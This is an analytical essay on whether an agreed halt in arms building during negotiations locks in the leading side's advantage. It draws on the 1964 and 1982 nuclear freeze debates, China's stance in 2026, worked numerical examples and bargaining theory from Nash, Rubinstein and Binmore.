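# Whether a standstill during negotiations entrenches the existing balance of capability

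## What a standstill is, and why it is said to favour the leader

Negotiations to limit a weapon, or any other capability that rivals fear in each other's hands, can take years. The rivals can agree to a standstill, in which both stop building until they have a result. The usual objection comes from the side that is behind, which argues that a halt would keep it there. Because the objection depends on who is behind, a government can dismiss it in one decade and raise it in another, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did.

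In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on their strategic nuclear missiles, bombers and defences. The Soviet government refused, saying that the measure would freeze it into strategic inferiority, according to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a survey of the arms control debate from the US National Academies. In March 1982 President Ronald Reagan rejected a freeze, telling reporters that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", that a freeze would therefore be dangerous to the United States, and that it would leave Moscow no incentive to negotiate reductions (Reagan Library, 1982).

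The evidence for the Soviet motive in 1964 comes largely from American accounts. In public, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the plan on other grounds. *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* (1964), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, records that he called it an excuse to build medium-range and tactical weapons and complained that it left existing stockpiles alone. The historians of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) record further Soviet complaints about inspection and a joint NATO nuclear force then under discussion, and judge that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. Governments rarely like to announce that they are behind, and when Reagan did so, Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* noted that he had gone well beyond anything his recent predecessors had said.

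### Forms of standstill

A standstill is an agreed or declared halt to building, testing or deploying a capability while negotiations go on. Diplomats and campaigners have more often used the words "freeze" and "moratorium", and have applied both to arrangements that differ in who stops, how the halt begins and when it ends.

A halt can be unilateral or mutual. On 16 March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that his country had unilaterally stopped deploying its SS-20 medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. According to NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*, the halt would hold only while the United States made no practical preparations to put its new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe. A unilateral halt on such terms is in effect an offer of a mutual one, and a mutual halt can leave the two sides with unequal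 holdings. By Washington's count, the Soviet Union already had 300 SS-20s in place, while NATO had deployed none of its planned 572 missiles.

Brezhnev simply declared his halt, but a negotiated halt needs talks of its own. In the early 1980s American campaigners pressed for a comprehensive freeze, which would have stopped the testing, production and deployment of all nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. According to the National Academies, many critics expected negotiators to spend years on details such as which repairs to permit and how to treat aircraft that can carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, and they pointed out that building would continue in the meantime. In 1964 Johnson's officials had similarly estimated that their freeze would take three or four years to negotiate. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they drew some comfort from this because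 the joint NATO force might exist by then. A declared halt avoids the delay but is less precise, because each side decides for itself what it has promised. Each side can also withdraw its promise as easily as it made it.

Standstills also vary in duration. In February 1981 Brezhnev proposed a moratorium on new medium-range missile facilities in Europe, to run from the opening of negotiations until the parties concluded a permanent treaty. This halt was open-ended, so it would have continued indefinitely if they never concluded one. The Democratic Party's 1984 platform promised more limited moratoria, which would last for a fixed period during negotiations and only as long as the Soviet Union observed the same ones.

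A standstill also differs from a reduction because it leaves all existing weapons in place. Johnson separated the two in a later message, collected by the American Presidency Project, which described significant cuts in missiles and bombers as something to explore if the freeze made progress. Strictly, then, his freeze would have been a standstill only in relation to the later talks on cuts, as would the comprehensive freeze of the 1980s.

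The word "freeze" has been used for both a standstill during negotiations and a final ceiling, which are different things. In 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield asked for a freeze followed by reductions, while Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner asked for reductions to equal and much lower levels, followed by a long-term freeze. Reagan rejected the first proposal and endorsed the second. These positions were consistent, because the Jackson-Warner freeze would have begun only once the two sides were equal, so it could not have held either of them in second place.

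Reductions can draw the same complaint. In April 1964 the Romanian delegate to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva objected that cutting nuclear delivery vehicles by equal percentages would preserve whatever strategic advantage those proposing it thought they had. General Burns of Canada had answered that such a cut would not increase the advantage. Both were right, in a sense. If one side has 60 missiles and the other 40, halving both forces leaves 30 and 20, which keeps the ratio the same but halves the difference. A standstill keeps both the ratio and the difference the same.

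### Two taxi firms

The vocabulary is easier to follow in an example that doesn't involve missiles. Suppose two taxi firms, North and South, serve the same airport. North runs 60 cabs and adds two a month, while South runs 40 and adds five. They open talks on a permanent cap on fleet size, and North suggests that neither firm buy another cab until they have agreed on the cap.

North is the leader and South the follower only in the sense that North has 20 more cabs when the standstill would begin. The cabs a firm already owns are its stock, and its monthly purchases are its flow. A standstill stops the flow but leaves the stock unchanged.

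To judge North's suggestion, South needs to know the baseline path, which is how the gap would have developed without a halt. South gains three cabs a month on North, so the gap would be 11 after three months and 2 after six, and South would overtake North during the seventh. If the talks last six months, a standstill leaves South 20 cabs behind at the end instead of 2, a loss of 18 cabs relative to North.

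Let *G* be the gap at the start, *l* and *f* the number of cabs that leader and follower add each month, and *t* the length of the talks in months. Without a halt, the gap at the end is *G* − (*f* − *l*)*t*, and with one it is still *G*. The halt therefore sets the follower back by (*f* − *l*)*t*, whatever the value of *G*. South would lose the same 18 cabs whether it started 5 or 50 behind. If the rates were swapped, so that North added five a month and South two, the gap after six months without a halt would be 38, and the same standstill would leave South 18 cabs better off.

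A standstill entrenches a gap in capability if it makes the gap larger or longer-lasting than on the baseline path, or if it leads the parties to write the gap into the final terms. It is not enough that the gap existed before the standstill and remains after it.

Another danger is that the halt ends in a breakout, in which one side suddenly resumes buying, or has been buying in secret, to gain an advantage before the other can answer. Suppose North has kept credit and trained drivers in reserve and can put 15 new cabs on the road within a week of walking out, while South's dealer needs two months to deliver. If the airport awards its yearly contract a month after North starts, South's response window, the time in which an answer would still count, is one month, which is too short for its dealer to deliver.

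In 1982 Americans disagreed about which superpower was ahead in nuclear weapons. Supporters of a nuclear freeze held that the two were roughly level, because the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles while the United States had more warheads and many more intercontinental bombers. Reagan's officials looked at the same forces and concluded that the United States was dangerously behind. Judgements about which side is the leader are often disputed in this way, and both sides can sincerely believe that they are the follower.

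### What "entrench" can mean

People who warn that a halt would entrench the leader may have any of three harms in mind.

The mildest form of the claim is that the gap persists during the talks. South spends six months with 40 cabs when it could have had 70, and loses fares every week. Even a perfectly equal final agreement does not recover those fares. For a state, the equivalent loss is a period of greater vulnerability. Critics of the comprehensive freeze feared that in a crisis an unfavourable balance might encourage a Soviet attack, and a crisis could come at any point in the negotiations.

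A second harm is that the parties carry the gap into the final terms. They may do so openly, by making the frozen figures of 60 and 40 permanent caps. Or the gap may affect the terms indirectly, if North extracts other concessions because it is under less pressure to settle. The same critics complained that inferiority would put the United States in a poor bargaining position. This harm can occur even if the gap does not widen during the talks, and a long standstill can end in equal ceilings without causing it.

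The halt may also outlast the talks. If negotiations stall and nobody wants to be the first to start building again, a measure meant for six months can become the settlement, without any final terms being agreed. The National Academies note that some critics of the comprehensive freeze warned that reductions might prove impossible to negotiate afterwards if the Soviet Union was satisfied with the frozen levels. Reagan made the same point in his remark about incentives, that the leading side has little reason to finish negotiating if it is content with the interim arrangement.

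### The objection in four premises

In full, the follower's argument needs four claims:

1. Without the halt, the follower would have gained ground.
2. The terms of a deal follow the balance at the time the parties strike it.
3. The halt covers whatever decides the balance, and both sides can see that it does.
4. The halt lasts, or the follower cannot undo it on equal terms.

Edwin Meese, a counsellor to Reagan, gave the popular version of the argument in March 1982. NZPA-Reuter reported that he compared Brezhnev's announcement to a football team that leads 50 to nothing two-thirds of the way through a game and then wants to freeze the score. The comparison leaves out the claim that the trailing side would otherwise gain ground. At the pace so far, the game would finish 75 to nothing, so the losing team would be better off with a freeze. The administration had a better argument, because it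 expected to gain ground. It had new land-based missiles, bombers and submarine missiles on the way, and a comprehensive freeze would have stopped them all. In an address on 17 April, Reagan maintained that to achieve parity the country had to show the will to reach it "by our own effort" (Reagan Library, 1982).

Reagan gave an example of how the balance affects terms. He told reporters in March that nobody had talked of reducing the Soviet medium-range missiles until the European allies asked for American missiles to set against them. None of those American missiles was in Europe when he spoke, and NATO did not plan to begin deploying them until late 1983. If Reagan was right about what brought Moscow to the table, the prospect of deployment had been enough. Terms may then depend less on the number of weapons on the day of signature than on the direction in which the balance is moving, or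 on what each side would get if the talks failed, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. A standstill that left the follower's programme ready to resume would weaken its bargaining position less than the premise implies. The leader also faces a commitment problem, because a follower that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep today's terms. This is one reason for a leader to want the halt.

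The claim about coverage is easy to overlook, because most people assume a freeze stops everything. Tsarapkin complained that the American plan of 1964 would merely shift effort into other weapons. American officials dismissed Brezhnev's halt because it exempted SS-20s east of the Urals, many of which could still reach Western Europe or easily be moved within range. Critics of the comprehensive freeze complained that it would lock the United States into inferiority, and also that it left out Soviet air defences and anti-submarine warfare, so the American deterrent would erode further each year. They did not always separate these complaints, but both can be true because they concern different parts of the balance. Where a halt leaves something out, the balance there keeps shifting, and either side may gain. Secret building has the same effect even when a halt covers everything on paper. The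 Reagan administration expected that an open society would comply with a freeze while its rival's compliance remained in doubt.

If the halt ends after six months and both taxi firms go back to buying at their old rates, South overtakes its rival in the thirteenth month instead of the seventh, a delay of half a year. It would stay behind for good only if the halt never ended or its rival could restart faster. Supporters of the comprehensive freeze wanted to prevent a faster restart, so they insisted on covering production as well as deployment. Otherwise, either side could stockpile weapons and deploy them quickly if the agreement broke down.

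The premises can fail separately, and the follower does not need all of them for every complaint. To show that the gap will persist through the talks, it needs only the claims about gaining ground and coverage. To show that it will end up with worse terms, it also needs the claim about bargaining. The claim about gaining ground determines which side the halt harms. The other claims determine how much the halt matters, and they apply equally when the follower is losing ground. If South is falling behind, terms follow the balance, and the halt is complete and lasting, then South has good reason to propose the standstill itself.

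## The gap today and the gap that was coming

Whether a halt hurts the side that is behind depends on whether the gap would otherwise have narrowed or widened. This is usually harder to establish than which side has more missiles today.

Suppose the leader has 100 missiles and the follower has 60. If the leader adds 5 a year and the follower adds 15, after two years they have 110 and 90, and the gap has fallen from 40 to 20. A two-year halt would keep the gap at 40, leaving the follower 20 missiles further behind than if both had kept building. If instead the leader adds 20 a year and the follower adds 10, they reach 140 and 80, and the gap grows to 60. The same halt would then leave the follower 20 missiles less far behind. The starting gap is the same in both cases, so being behind is not by itself a reason for a government to refuse a halt.

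The comparison between today's gap and the one that was coming also depends on how the gap is measured. If the leader has 100 missiles and adds 15 a year, while the follower has 60 and adds 10, they will have 130 and 80 after two years. The difference will have widened from 40 to 50, but the follower will have risen from 60 per cent of the leader's strength to nearly 62, because it started from a smaller base. The difference is a fair guide to what the leader would have left over if each side would fire mainly at the other's missiles. If each side aims at cities, neither measure may mean much once the follower can destroy all the cities it wants to.

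Steady rates are also a simplification, since governments buy weapons in programmes that start, peak and finish. Suppose the leader is completing a large order and will add 20 missiles this year and none afterwards, while the follower is opening new factories and will add 5 this year and 25 in each later year. Without a halt, the gap would go from 40 missiles to 55 after one year, 30 after two and 5 after three. A halt would hold it at 40, so the follower would be 15 missiles better off at the end of a one-year halt than without one, but 10 worse off at the end of a two-year halt. Analysts can therefore disagree in good faith about the trend if one is considering next year and the other the year after.

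### The freeze of 1964

Johnson proposed his freeze when American planners were close to deciding that they had enough missiles, and the Soviet build-up had barely begun. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1963, published by the U.S. State Department, put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers on 1 October that year. It projected 205 to 235 by mid-1964 and 250 to 350 by mid-1965.

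American plans were much larger. Six weeks before the offer, Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, proposed savings on a planned force of 950 Minuteman missiles, then the newest American ICBM, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The Air Force had wanted more missiles. Gordon proposed taking six months longer to complete the last 150. Among the likely objections, he listed that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget that, for the first time, contained no further strategic build-up. Since the United States was already thinking of levelling off, a halt would have required it to give up little.

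The offer covered the characteristics of strategic vehicles as well as their numbers, so in principle it ruled out both better missiles and additional ones. It is unclear how strict the limits would have been. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American officials did not settle how many missiles each side could keep producing and testing, or what to do about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming ones. The plan also left out Britain's missiles. According to Press, Tsarapkin complained in Geneva that it would not affect the Polaris submarine missiles Britain was getting from the United States.

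Soviet delegates attacked parts of the plan in the spring but generally reserved judgement until August, when the Americans set out the inspections they wanted. In July, Peter Thomas, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians still would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). Tsarapkin later hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their demand for inspections, but he made no counterproposal.

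A rival plan from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, shows the Soviet view of the balance more clearly. Both countries would destroy most of their delivery vehicles early in a programme of general disarmament and keep a small "nuclear umbrella" until the end. American officials inferred from Soviet statements that this might mean fewer than 100 vehicles each. They rejected the plan, partly because it would have given up American superiority at the outset. The United States, which was ahead, wanted to freeze the two forces where they stood, while the Soviet Union wanted to reduce them to similar numbers. Eighteen years later Reagan, who believed that the United States had fallen behind, also wanted reductions before a freeze.

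The Soviet government had good reason to refuse, judging by ICBM launchers. A freeze in mid-1964 would have held it to a little over 200 launchers. By 1972, when the two governments did freeze launcher numbers, the Soviet Union had or was building 1,618, compared with 1,054 for the United States, according to a NATO paper held by the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

American analysts had not expected this. In the *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1964, from the same U.S. State Department series, they projected 400 to 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1970, which would still have left the United States ahead. They also warned that Soviet programmes might be interrupted, as earlier ones had been. By the late 1960s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to match the United States in ICBM launchers during the coming year and then probably to exceed 1,000, according to a paper in the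 National Security Archive, a collection of declassified records.

Soviet leaders may not have foreseen it either. Nikita Khrushchev, who was in power when Johnson made his offer, had paid for missiles by cutting conventional forces, which kept defence spending fairly stable. His colleagues overthrew him in October 1964 and ended that policy, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. The delegates who resisted the freeze that spring may have been protecting a smaller build-up than the one that followed. Their refusal looks wiser in hindsight than it could have looked with the information available at the time.

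Officials in Washington disagreed about the trend. In 1965 the disarmament agency estimated that continuing the arms race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years. The CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission questioned this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had already warned that the American lead in nuclear material would narrow after 1965, and that halting production might then no longer be an advantage. A country that expects its lead to shrink wants a halt early, while the lead is still large.

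The United States remained interested in a halt as its lead shrank. In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that they had no objection to exploring with Moscow ways of levelling off both sides' offensive and defensive missiles. A halt still has some value to a country whose lead has nearly gone if it stops a build-up that is about to overtake that country.

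The Soviet Union had drawn level with the United States in launchers but remained far behind in warheads. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, gives a research institute's estimate from about 1970 of more than 6,000 American warheads on missiles that could in theory reach Soviet territory, and some 2,000 Soviet warheads on missiles able to hit the continental United States. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an American missile in Europe or at sea needs less range to reach the Soviet Union than a Soviet missile needs to reach the American interior.

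That complicates the verdict on 1964. A country can add warheads without adding launchers by putting several on each missile, and by 1966 the Joint Chiefs wanted to develop such missiles. A freeze on characteristics would probably have hindered this. The freeze would have stopped Soviet growth in launchers and might have limited American growth in warheads. Moscow's refusal was sensible if it needed launchers most, and its conduct over the next six years suggests that it thought it did.

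### Who was ahead in 1982

The American debate of the 1980s began with "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a memorandum circulated in 1980 by Randall Forsberg, who directed a small research institute in Massachusetts. She argued that the next generation of counterforce weapons, which could destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they were launched, would upset the existing balance and make nuclear war more likely in a crisis, and that the superpowers should therefore stop the arms race at once.

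Her halt was much wider than Johnson's and became the campaigners' comprehensive freeze. According to the National Academies, it also covered making fissile material for weapons. Each country could maintain what it had and replace an old submarine with a new one, as long as the new one carried existing missiles.

Kennedy and Hatfield brought the freeze proposal to the Senate on 10 March 1982. Their resolution left the two governments to decide "when and how" to achieve the freeze, and suggested annual percentages for the reductions that would follow. It was based on the premise that the two sides were at essential parity. If the Soviets were ahead, both the freeze and the percentage reductions would preserve their lead. Jackson and Warner put equal reductions first because they thought there was a destabilising imbalance.

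The rival judgements about who was ahead came from stressing different measures:

| Measure | Side said to be ahead | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of ICBMs | Soviet Union | Opponents of the freeze |
| Total strategic warheads | United States | Supporters |
| Intercontinental bombers and their payload | United States | Supporters |
| Small, accurate long-range cruise missiles | United States | Supporters |
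| Intermediate-range missiles facing NATO | Soviet Union, by about 600 to none | Opponents |

Opponents who took Reagan's side conceded that the Soviets did not lead in warheads, but claimed they led in every other static measure (simple count of forces). This contradicts the supporters' figures for bombers unless the two camps counted different aircraft, which they may well have done. American specialists had argued for years over whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber. Jeffrey Barlow, in the Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982), treated it as having intercontinental range and complained that the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 did not count it.

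Barlow also distrusted weapon totals. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 delivery systems, but he expected it to scrap its oldest and keep the heavy SS-18 missiles that threatened American silos. Supporters of the freeze also distrusted totals. They doubted that a lead in any category of weapon was worth much, because each country had many times what it needed to destroy the other's cities.

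The disagreement over the trend was less visible because both camps mostly discussed the present. Critics pointed out that in ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new kinds of ICBM, new submarines with new missiles, the Backfire and the SS-20, while the United States had deployed no new ICBM. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* made the same complaint, that the Soviet Union had been racing alone, but acknowledged that the United States had been cutting back only "until recently".

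That qualification matters because, if the Soviet Union had kept gaining as it had in the 1970s, the United States would have been like the follower in the second version of the example, which benefits from a halt. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the supposed Soviet advantage. Anyone who believed that projection, and believed that Moscow would comply, should have thought a freeze in 1982 would benefit the United States.

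The administration's objection makes sense on a different forecast, in which the new American missiles and bombers would reverse the gap. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a book about the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, describes Reagan's core supporters as wanting a modernisation that would match and then surpass the Soviets in every category. A freeze would have prevented that modernisation.

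Supporters of the freeze agreed that the American weapons were coming but expected Moscow to match them. After several years and a great deal of spending, the gap would be about the same, and both sides would have weapons better suited to striking first. On that forecast, neither side would lose relative position under a freeze. A third group accepted that the two sides were level but still opposed the freeze, because some existing weapons on both sides were vulnerable to attack and a halt would prevent either side from replacing them with safer ones. That objection would apply even if the two sides were going to remain level.

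Several senators tried to answer this complaint with a "build-down", in which each side could deploy a new warhead only if it retired two old ones. Both sides could have modernised while their totals fell. By the autumn of 1983 the administration had added a more elaborate version to its own negotiating position.

Moscow's behaviour fits the first premise fairly well. In 1964 it was behind and about to build quickly, and it refused a freeze. In May 1982, with new American programmes on the way, Brezhnev asked for a freeze on strategic arms as soon as talks began. In October 1983 the Soviet Union put a comprehensive freeze before the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 19. The Soviet government said the proposal rested on existing parity. Moscow can't have expected Washington to accept, and the administration dismissed the proposal as propaganda. These offers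 are therefore weaker evidence of how much Moscow valued a freeze than a signed agreement would be.

Congress never settled which side was ahead. On 5 August 1982 the House rejected a resolution for a freeze followed by reductions by 204 votes to 202, and after heavy White House lobbying it passed the alternative that put equal reductions first. On 4 May 1983 it approved a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The balance of forces had hardly changed in those nine months, but the November elections had changed the membership of the House, and supporters of the freeze claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats.

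Opponents had also attached amendments to the 1983 resolution that directly addressed the objection that a freeze would entrench the existing balance. Under these amendments, the freeze would end if the two sides did not achieve reductions within a specified time, it would cover air defences against nuclear bombers, and it would not limit American forces to levels below the Soviet ones. Supporters and opponents both claimed victory, but Reagan denounced the result, and in October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40.

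Later scholarship fits the supporters' account of the gap better than Reagan's. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* finds that the United States kept its advantage in total strategic warheads and in the survivability of its forces while the Soviet ICBM force grew. American alarm came largely from particular measures, such as the combined throw weight, or payload, of the launchers each side would have left after an attack. The Soviet "definite margin of superiority" was therefore at best a lead in some categories.

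This weakens the case against the freeze less than one might expect. If the American programmes were going to outpace the Soviet ones, a freeze would have denied the United States the same number of missiles and bombers whether the country was behind, level or ahead at the start. But a country that is level or ahead when it refuses a freeze cannot claim that the halt would hold it in an inferior position. Its objection is that it would give up a prospective lead, which a rival is less likely to respect.

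### China and the larger arsenals

By 2026 China was in a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1964, with a far smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States or Russia and a programme to enlarge it. Donald Trump had pressed for "denuclearisation" talks before he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The declaration set no limits on arsenals, although the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces had expired that February.

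Chinese officials have long answered such requests by saying that the United States and Russia have larger arsenals and so have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce theirs first. Their case is strong on the first premise as long as China's arsenal is growing faster than the other two, because a halt in 2026 would stop a build-up in progress and leave China well behind both. But Washington and Moscow are modernising too, and with the treaty gone nothing prevents them from deploying more weapons. If they did so faster than China could build, a halt would start to favour Beijing.

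China has reasons other than the gap. It suspended an earlier round of talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it has proposed a different kind of agreement, under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. ECFR notes that Beijing told Washington in advance about missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, which suggests that it objects less to measures that don't limit the size of its arsenal.

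The demand that the largest arsenals should cut first makes some sense. A country with a large surplus can give up part of it without much danger, and doing so shows a smaller rival that it isn't trying to keep the gap. Johnson did something similar in 1964, when he announced cuts in American production of plutonium and enriched uranium without demanding inspections. The United States then held far larger stocks than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev announced cuts of his own by prior arrangement, though the historians of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubt that the Soviet Union kept its promise to stop building two large reactors.

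Leaders answer that the follower hasn't said where it will stop. If the leader in the example cuts 10 missiles a year while the follower keeps adding 15, after two years the follower will be ahead, 90 to 80. It might promise beforehand to stop at equality, but by then it would have the factories and momentum to keep building, and the old leader would have little left to bargain with. The United States also faces two nuclear rivals, so cuts that keep it level with Russia shrink both countries' lead over China.

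Britain and France have also been reluctant to join wider talks, mainly because their arsenals are small. ECFR expects China's projected force to far surpass both, even after the increases they have announced. If the larger power must always move first, as Beijing argues, Britain and France could one day make the same argument to China.

A common ceiling avoids some of this. In the example, a ceiling of 100 holds the leader where it is and lets the follower grow to 90 in two years. That leaves a gap of 10, compared with 20 under no agreement and 40 under a halt. ECFR raises the possibility of the three powers voluntarily observing the expired treaty's limit of 700 deployed intercontinental missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to pass that figure even if it loaded every launcher it has.

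China might accept such a limit for that reason. The United States would get less from it, since China could keep building for some time before the ceiling made any difference. But the United States would gain a stated point at which China's growth is supposed to end, which China has so far declined to give.

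## How the balance during talks shapes the final terms

A halt that stops a follower from catching up may also worsen the follower's treaty terms. Bargaining theory offers a way to estimate by how much.

### Splitting the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two people will divide a gain that they can obtain only by agreeing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field, list his assumptions: both people are highly rational, each can accurately compare his desires for different things, and they are equally skilled at bargaining. The rule starts from the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. Nash's solution is the division that makes the following product as large as possible:

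(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is what a side gets from the deal and *d* is its disagreement payoff. If the parties can transfer benefits to each other one for one, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is the amount that agreement adds to the total. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of UC San Diego lecture notes, describes Nash's rule as generalising this equal split of gains to cases where benefits don't transfer one for one.

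Suppose an arms agreement would be worth 100 to two rivals together, in money saved and danger avoided. They can shift the benefit between them by adjusting ceilings, exemptions and inspection rights. Without an agreement, the leader would get 50 and the follower 20. If they split the additional 30 equally, the leader ends up with 65 and the follower with 35.

If the follower catches up during the talks, as it would if the baseline gap were shrinking, disagreement might leave the leader with 40 and the follower with 30. The surplus is still 30, but the shares are now 55 and 45. A halt that prevented the follower from catching up would therefore reduce its share of the final terms by 10 out of 100, in addition to whatever it lost during the talks.

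With 100 to divide, the leader's share is 50 plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and the follower's. Raising both payoffs by the same amount does not change the terms. When the follower cut the difference from 30 to 10, its share rose by 10. The follower's second premise, that terms follow the balance, is therefore right in Nash's framework, although each side's share changes by only half as much as the difference in payoffs.

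The argument that a standstill entrenches the existing balance is weakest where it assumes that fewer weapons mean a worse outcome in the negotiations. If the side that is behind has 60 missiles, and those can already destroy every city it wants to threaten, stopping at 60 may not weaken its bargaining position at all. The launcher freeze of 1972 was unequal but led to equal ceilings, which suggests that a treaty's terms can't be predicted directly from a count of weapons.

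### Delay and breakdown

When rivals fail to agree, the talks may drag on under their interim arrangement, or both the talks and the arrangement may collapse. During a standstill, these two situations can have very different payoffs, so it matters which one belongs in Nash's formula.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two versions of a game in which players take turns making offers. The players want to settle in one version because they are impatient, and in the other because each refusal risks a breakdown in the negotiations. As the pressure to agree in each round becomes very small, both versions lead to Nash's solution.

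In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining between impatient players. A player who receives an offer can accept it, or refuse and make a counter-offer one period later. Each can work out what the other would get by waiting, so the first offer is just good enough to accept, and they settle at once. Going first is an advantage, but it disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Two equally patient players then divide the gain equally, while a more patient player gets more.

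The later survey by Binmore and colleagues explains that the two versions use different disagreement points. Where losses from delay matter more than the risk of collapse, the disagreement point is what each side receives while the impasse continues. In a pay dispute, that is what the firm and the workers each receive during the strike. Where the risk of collapse matters more, it is what each side receives after the talks collapse.

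Suppose a standstill gives the leader 50 a year and the follower 20. If the talks collapsed, the follower would resume its build-up and the payoffs would soon be 40 and 30. The parties will agree on 65 and 35 if they settle because they are tired of waiting, but on 55 and 45 if they settle because they fear a collapse. The second set of terms is the same as if the follower had caught up during the talks, so in that case the standstill lowers the follower's payoff each year it lasts but does not worsen its final terms.

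Most negotiators feel both pressures. The survey gives a formula for combining them, which in annual terms makes each side's disagreement payoff

(*r* × interim payoff + *λ* × payoff after collapse) ÷ (*r* + *λ*)

where *r* is the rate at which the side discounts the future and *λ* is the yearly risk of collapse. If both sides discount at 5 per cent and the risk is 15 per cent, the payoff after collapse has three-quarters of the weight. Disagreement is then worth 42.5 to the leader and 27.5 to the follower, and they settle on 57.5 and 42.5. The follower gets better terms from a standstill that could plausibly fail, and the leader from one that looks secure. This is awkward for diplomats, who would normally want an interim arrangement to be as stable as possible.

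Talks in this model collapse by accident, and a deliberate walk-out has a different effect. In the survey's main model, the option to leave changes the terms only if it is worth more than the share a player would get by staying, because otherwise the other player can ignore the threat. A follower expecting 35 therefore gains nothing by threatening to leave for 30. If leaving were worth 40, the follower would get 40 and the leader would keep 60.

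That result depends on when players can leave. It holds if a player can leave only after refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues point out that if players can leave after the other side refuses their offer, there may be several possible outcomes, and in some of them the threat to leave is believable. They compare this second arrangement to quick deals over the telephone and think the first fits face-to-face bargaining better. Arms talks are mostly face to face, but governments also issue ultimatums.

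The models above also treat interim payoffs as given, whereas rivals in an arms race choose them every month by deciding how much to build. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' actions determine what they receive while they disagree. They found that the game can then have several equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts a single set of terms. A standstill removes some of this uncertainty by fixing what both sides do during the talks. It also stops them from using new construction as a threat, which matters most to the side with more to build.

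### When the leader can afford to wait

A standstill that suits the leader leaves the leader less to gain from a final agreement. If the standstill gives the leader 60 a year instead of 50, and the follower still gets 20, only 20 remains to be divided. The final terms become 70 for the leader and 30 for the follower, so settling gains the leader 10 instead of 15. If the interim payoffs were already 70 and 30, neither side would gain anything by finishing the negotiations.

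In Rubinstein's basic model, however, a comfortable leader gets better terms without any stalling. Both players know how much delay would hurt the other, so they can see how the bargaining would end and settle immediately. The model therefore doesn't explain why real negotiations last for years.

One explanation is that neither side knows who can hold out longer. adambrown.info's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and international cooperation*, a set of study notes on a 1998 article by the political scientist James Fearon, describes a model in which neither state knows how much the other suffers from having no agreement. They wage a war of attrition, and a state that suffers less holds out longer for a better deal. Enduring the delay shows the other side that it is strong.

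If the leader loses little during a standstill, it can easily hold out, so longer delays become likely. The follower will also learn less from those delays about how much the leader wants a treaty, because a leader that badly wants one can wait almost as easily as one that doesn't care.

Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of delay, whatever share they eventually receive. If the player who makes the first offer loses less per round than the other, it gets the whole gain. If it loses more, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's loss from one round. Suppose the gain is 100 and the leader makes the first offer. If the leader loses 1 per round and the follower loses 2, the leader gets all 100. If the leader's loss rises to 3, it gets only 2. Real treaties are unlikely to change this sharply, but a modest loss to the leader from delay can help a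 follower a lot. When both players lose the same amount per round, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players reject offers and delay agreement.

A follower could therefore ask for a halt that is less comfortable for the leader. The leader might take some of its existing missiles off alert during the talks. If that cut the leader's interim payoff from 50 to 40 and left the follower's at 20, the surplus would rise to 40, and the terms would move from 65 for the leader and 35 for the follower to 60 and 40. The leader would also have a stronger reason to settle, since it would gain 20 a year by doing so instead of 15.

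A deadline has a similar effect. Take a period of ten years, ignore discounting, and suppose again that the standstill yields 50 and 20 a year, while an unrestrained competition would yield 40 and 30. The disagreement payoff is then an average over the years before and after the halt expires:

| Length of halt if there is no deal | Average disagreement payoffs | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50 and 20 | 65 and 35 |
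| Five years | 45 and 25 | 60 and 40 |
| One year | 41 and 29 | 56 and 44 |

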